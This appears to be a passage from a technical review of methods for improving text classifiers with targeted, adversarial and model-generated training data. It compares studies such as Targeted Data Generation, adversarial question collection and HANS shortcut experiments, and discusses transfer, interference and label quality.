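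If 2 per cent of texts are hard, a loss of about 0.6 points on the others cancels a gain of 30 points on the hard ones. The proof applies to adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on altered versions of its examples. In the proof, a hard example is one that lacks the most reliable clue to its class. That definition fits an ambiguous synthetic review better than a clear one with an unusual word.

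### Estimating benefit and harm before writing new examples

He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, estimated both effects before generating any data. Their method, TDG, sorts the validation texts into clusters of similar texts and looks for clusters where the classifier does much worse than average. To estimate what more data would do, it retrains the classifier on the original data plus some existing examples from a cluster. It then calculates

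benefit: GC(*c*) = Acc(*M*′, *c*) − Acc(*M*, *c*)

harm: IC(*c*) = Acc(*M*, *D*) − Acc(*M*′, *D*),

where *M* is the original classifier, *M*′ the retrained one, *c* a set of held-out texts from the cluster and *D* the whole validation set. GC stands for "generalization in context" and IC for "interference in context". He and colleagues take the clusters with the highest error rates, average both measures over them, and prefer the way of clustering with the largest difference, GC − IC.

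This difference can be misleading because the two accuracies cover groups of very different sizes. Suppose retraining raises accuracy by 6 points in a cluster of 90 texts and lowers it by 0.2 points over all 5,000 validation texts. GC − IC looks excellent at 0.058, even though the classifier fixes about five errors in the cluster and makes ten more errors overall.

He and colleagues compared three ways of clustering on two tasks, SST and MNLI. SST contains sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first.

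| Basis for the clusters | SST benefit | SST harm | MNLI benefit | MNLI harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general similarity of the texts | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| the classifier's internal representation | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.028 | −0.002 |
| the same, with one label per cluster | 0.132 | 0.193 | 0.043 | 0.002 |

The last method gave the largest benefits, but probably for a bad reason. If every text in a cluster is negative, a classifier can improve on it by predicting "negative" more often, and on SST this did more harm than good. He and colleagues chose the second method for both tasks. On MNLI, GC − IC is higher for the last method (0.041 against 0.030), so they relied on judgement as well as the formula.

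On a third task, recognising duplicate questions on Quora, every way of clustering gave high harm, so He and colleagues decided against adding data. A pilot confirmed that adding data brought no clear benefit. The dataset's labels were inconsistent. "Is Deadpool overrated" was labelled a duplicate of "Why is Deadpool so overrated", but "Is life worth it?" was not labelled a duplicate of "What makes life worth living?" Correcting the labels might fix this problem, but adding more examples cannot.

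Jiang, Wang and colleagues make a similar point about factual knowledge in language models in *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026). A model may answer wrongly because it never learned a fact, cannot recall it reliably or cannot apply it, and each problem calls for different training data. Their method scored 5.17 points higher when it chose training data using an estimate of what the model could recall and apply than when it used only the location of the weakness.

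### What Targeted Data Generation gained and lost

For SST and MNLI, twelve people each worked on one cluster for 90 minutes. GPT-3 proposed texts similar to those in the cluster. The main classifier and a small model trained on the cluster both labelled the proposals, and the participants focused on texts where the two disagreed. They corrected the labels and kept the texts that the main classifier got wrong. Participants didn't have to state a cause, but unlike Lippmann's procedure, this one ran each text through the classifier and had a person judge its label.

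He and colleagues tested the result on held-out natural texts from the same datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Added training data | SST, 2 weak clusters | SST, all | MNLI, 10 weak clusters | MNLI, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.45 | 93.77 | 60.57 | 93.46 |
| automatic paraphrases of texts in the clusters | 80.02 | 92.26 | 53.32 | 86.45 |
| existing texts from the clusters | 80.45 | 93.89 | – | – |
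| GPT-3 texts based on random examples | 78.91 | 93.17 | – | – |
| TDG | 83.00 | 94.32 | 64.85 | 93.62 |

TDG improved the classifier on the weak clusters without lowering overall accuracy. Adding the same number of GPT-3 texts based on random examples made the classifier worse, at least on SST. This comparison is especially useful because it is close to the control that Lippmann and colleagues lacked. The overall gains from TDG are tiny. The gain of 0.55 points on SST is two or three of the 436 test sentences, and the gain of 0.16 points on MNLI is about eight of 4,908 pairs.

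The paraphrases lowered overall accuracy on MNLI by seven points, and in one cluster accuracy dropped from 76 to 26 per cent. This is probably because a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning of one sentence, so that the old label no longer fits the pair. Adding data for known weak spots can therefore reduce accuracy if nobody checks the labels.

Repairs can also interfere with each other. He and colleagues write that every cluster improved, but when they trained the classifier on all the new data together, its accuracy on three of the ten MNLI clusters did not change. For one of those three, accuracy had risen from 56 to 67 per cent when they trained the classifier on that cluster's new texts alone. They suggest that patterns in different clusters may conflict. For example, "American" may point to one sentiment in texts about technology and another in texts about international relations.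 On MNLI, they had to use two original examples for every new one to limit the problem. Similar conflicts could have gone unnoticed in Lippmann's study.

### Training on questions that people wrote to fool a model

Research on adversarial data collection, in which people write examples to fool a model, provides larger tests of transfer. An early study, *Adversarial NLI* (2019), collected such examples over three rounds. Training on them gave the best results at the time on existing benchmarks for natural language inference, the task in MNLI.

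In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 people to three groups that wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. One group earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model BERT, another earned a bonus for each that fooled the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. Kaushik and colleagues then trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

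The table shows results for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with 11,300 new questions added to 23,100 original ones. The scores are the average percentages of answers that exactly match the reference answer. The three adversarial test sets come from earlier research in which people tried to fool other models. The other twelve are existing question-answering datasets, of which only DROP is adversarial.

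| Added questions | Three adversarial sets | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| random sample of questions written to fool BERT | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| only questions that did fool BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Questions written to fool BERT raised the score on the adversarial sets by ten points, but on the other datasets they helped less than ordinary questions did. The questions that succeeded in fooling BERT lowered the score there by more than four points. An evaluation on adversarial questions alone would have missed this loss. (For ELECTRA, most of the published scores in the last row repeat BERT's, which is probably a copying error.)

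The questions that fooled BERT were an unusual sample. People learned which kinds of questions BERT could answer and avoided them, so only 50 of the 1,130 questions that fooled it in the validation data began with "when", compared with 148 ordinary ones. Wrong reference answers may also have contributed, because selecting questions that BERT appears to get wrong also selects questions whose reference answers are wrong. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions.

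The parallel with Lippmann's method is imperfect, because the new questions made up a third of the training data instead of 2 per cent, and people wrote them without starting from a particular error. A smaller addition should do less damage. But the results are a good reason not to treat fewer errors under attack as evidence of fewer errors in ordinary use.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that the problem was stopping too early. They ran 20 rounds of an inference task based on ten paragraphs. One group of workers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, another tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and a third wrote sentences without a model. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, and at least three other workers checked every label.

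The test set was almost 1,000 new sentences that researchers had written without trying to fool a model. After the first four rounds, the classifier trained on ordinary data was the most accurate. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on sentences written against the updated model made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. A few rounds probably cover only a few weaknesses, while many rounds push people to find new ones. But the test sentences were about the same ten paragraphs as the training data, so the experiment shows transfer to a different style of writing, not to new subjects.

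Lippmann's method has only one round, and adversarial data did worst after one round in this comparison. The exploration hypothesis is supposed to cover new weaknesses without further rounds, but the teacher model generates it before the classifier has changed.

*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) found no such benefit for a different kind of model, UI-TARS-1.5, which locates buttons and other elements on a computer screen. After further training on synthetically altered screens, the model became less accurate, especially on the types of alteration it had trained on. Training on real data also lowered accuracy, though more evenly, which suggests a problem with the training settings. In one comparison, the model's score on a standard benchmark fell by about six points, but the benchmark could not show which abilities had suffered.

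### Synthetic data written without a target

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, examined whether ordinary synthetic data makes a known blind spot worse. Inference classifiers often learn to conclude that a second sentence follows from the first if it uses only words from the first. This shortcut usually works, but "The critic thanked the director" does not imply "The director thanked the critic". The HANS test set contains sentence pairs designed to expose this shortcut and two related ones.

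The classifier was Llama 2 7B. A second copy of the same model, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, wrote 1.8 million new pairs without any information about the classifier's errors. Zhang and Pavlick started with six versions of the classifier, trained on between 0 and 391,722 real pairs. They trained each one further on up to 73,080 synthetic pairs, or on the same number of real ones.

They expected accuracy to rise on ordinary MultiNLI pairs and fall on HANS. This happened only for the classifier that started with 20,000 real pairs. The classifier that started with all the real data also lost a good deal of accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, extra real pairs helped more on HANS than synthetic ones, or did less harm. The synthetic data did not reliably weaken or strengthen the shortcut.

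The composition of the data helps explain this. Among pairs whose second sentence used only words from the first, the shortcut gave the right label for 92 per cent of the synthetic pairs and 90 per cent of the real ones. A set of 73,080 synthetic pairs would contain about 940 such pairs that fit the shortcut and only about 90 that contradict it. So few counterexamples could hardly correct the classifier, but the synthetic pairs were only slightly more biased than the data it had already seen.

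Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately biased set of sentence pairs. The second sentence used only words from the first whenever it followed logically from the first, and never otherwise. Training on this set pushed accuracy towards zero on the HANS pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut.

Adding untargeted synthetic text is therefore an unreliable way to repair a blind spot, which gives some support to targeting. But Zhang and Pavlick's generator was no larger than the classifier, whereas GPT-3.5 was far more capable than BERT, so their experiment cannot replace the control missing from Lippmann's study. Targeted data would also need balance, because if the new pairs were all counterexamples, the classifier could learn the opposite shortcut, that a sentence never follows from another made of the same words.

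### Sameness and wrong labels in model-written data

The quality of the new texts also limits how well a repair can transfer. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) compared human-written datasets with synthetic ones of the same size from open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On a sentiment task with five labels, a classifier trained on human data was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 38 to 43 per cent for classifiers trained on synthetic data. On reviews from another source, Yelp, the figures were 57 per cent and 38 to 44 per cent. Both tests used natural data. The synthetic texts replaced the human ones completely, so the results indicate the quality of the texts, not the effect of adding a few to a large dataset.

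Lago and colleagues also measured how easily a classifier learns each example. If *p*ₜ is the probability it gives the correct label at point *t* in training, and there are *T* such points, the average is

γ = (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₜ + … + *p*_T)/*T*,

and the standard deviation of these probabilities measures how much they vary. An example with probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 has an average of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.21. An easy example has a high average and varies little. A mislabelled one may stay low throughout.

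Most of the synthetic datasets were easier to learn than the human ones, both on the sentiment task and on another task about emotions in tweets. Lago and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt, including one that asked for examples a classifier would find ambiguous, but the choice had no consistent effect. Lippmann's prompt, which asks for texts that could mislead the classifier, may therefore not produce such texts.

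*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports a similar pattern for images used in medical triage and robotic welding. Synthetic images that were correct and resembled the real data tended to be easier to classify than real images. They did not consistently help more than AugMix, which applies simple transformations to existing images.

The generated texts were also often repetitive. Lago and colleagues often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many texts as they needed, partly because they removed near-duplicates. Lippmann's similarity check discards only texts that are too unlike the training data, so it would not remove near-duplicates.

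Making the texts more varied can create wrong labels. In *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) had GPT-3 write training data for eight classification tasks. They increased variety by raising the temperature or by lowering the probability of words GPT-3 had already used often, but with both methods, more of the texts failed to match their labels. Including examples in the prompt improved the labels and, in some settings, slightly increased variety. Lippmann and colleagues, however, had left examples out because examples made the texts too similar.

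When Chung and colleagues used both methods of increasing variety and then corrected all the wrong labels, the accuracy of the trained classifiers rose by 14.4 points. Removing texts that fitted none of the labels did not help. Correcting 180 labels was enough for the classifiers to outperform GPT-3 prompted with a few examples of the same tasks. For IMDB, Lippmann's method adds only 500 texts, so one person could check every label in about four hours, at half a minute each.
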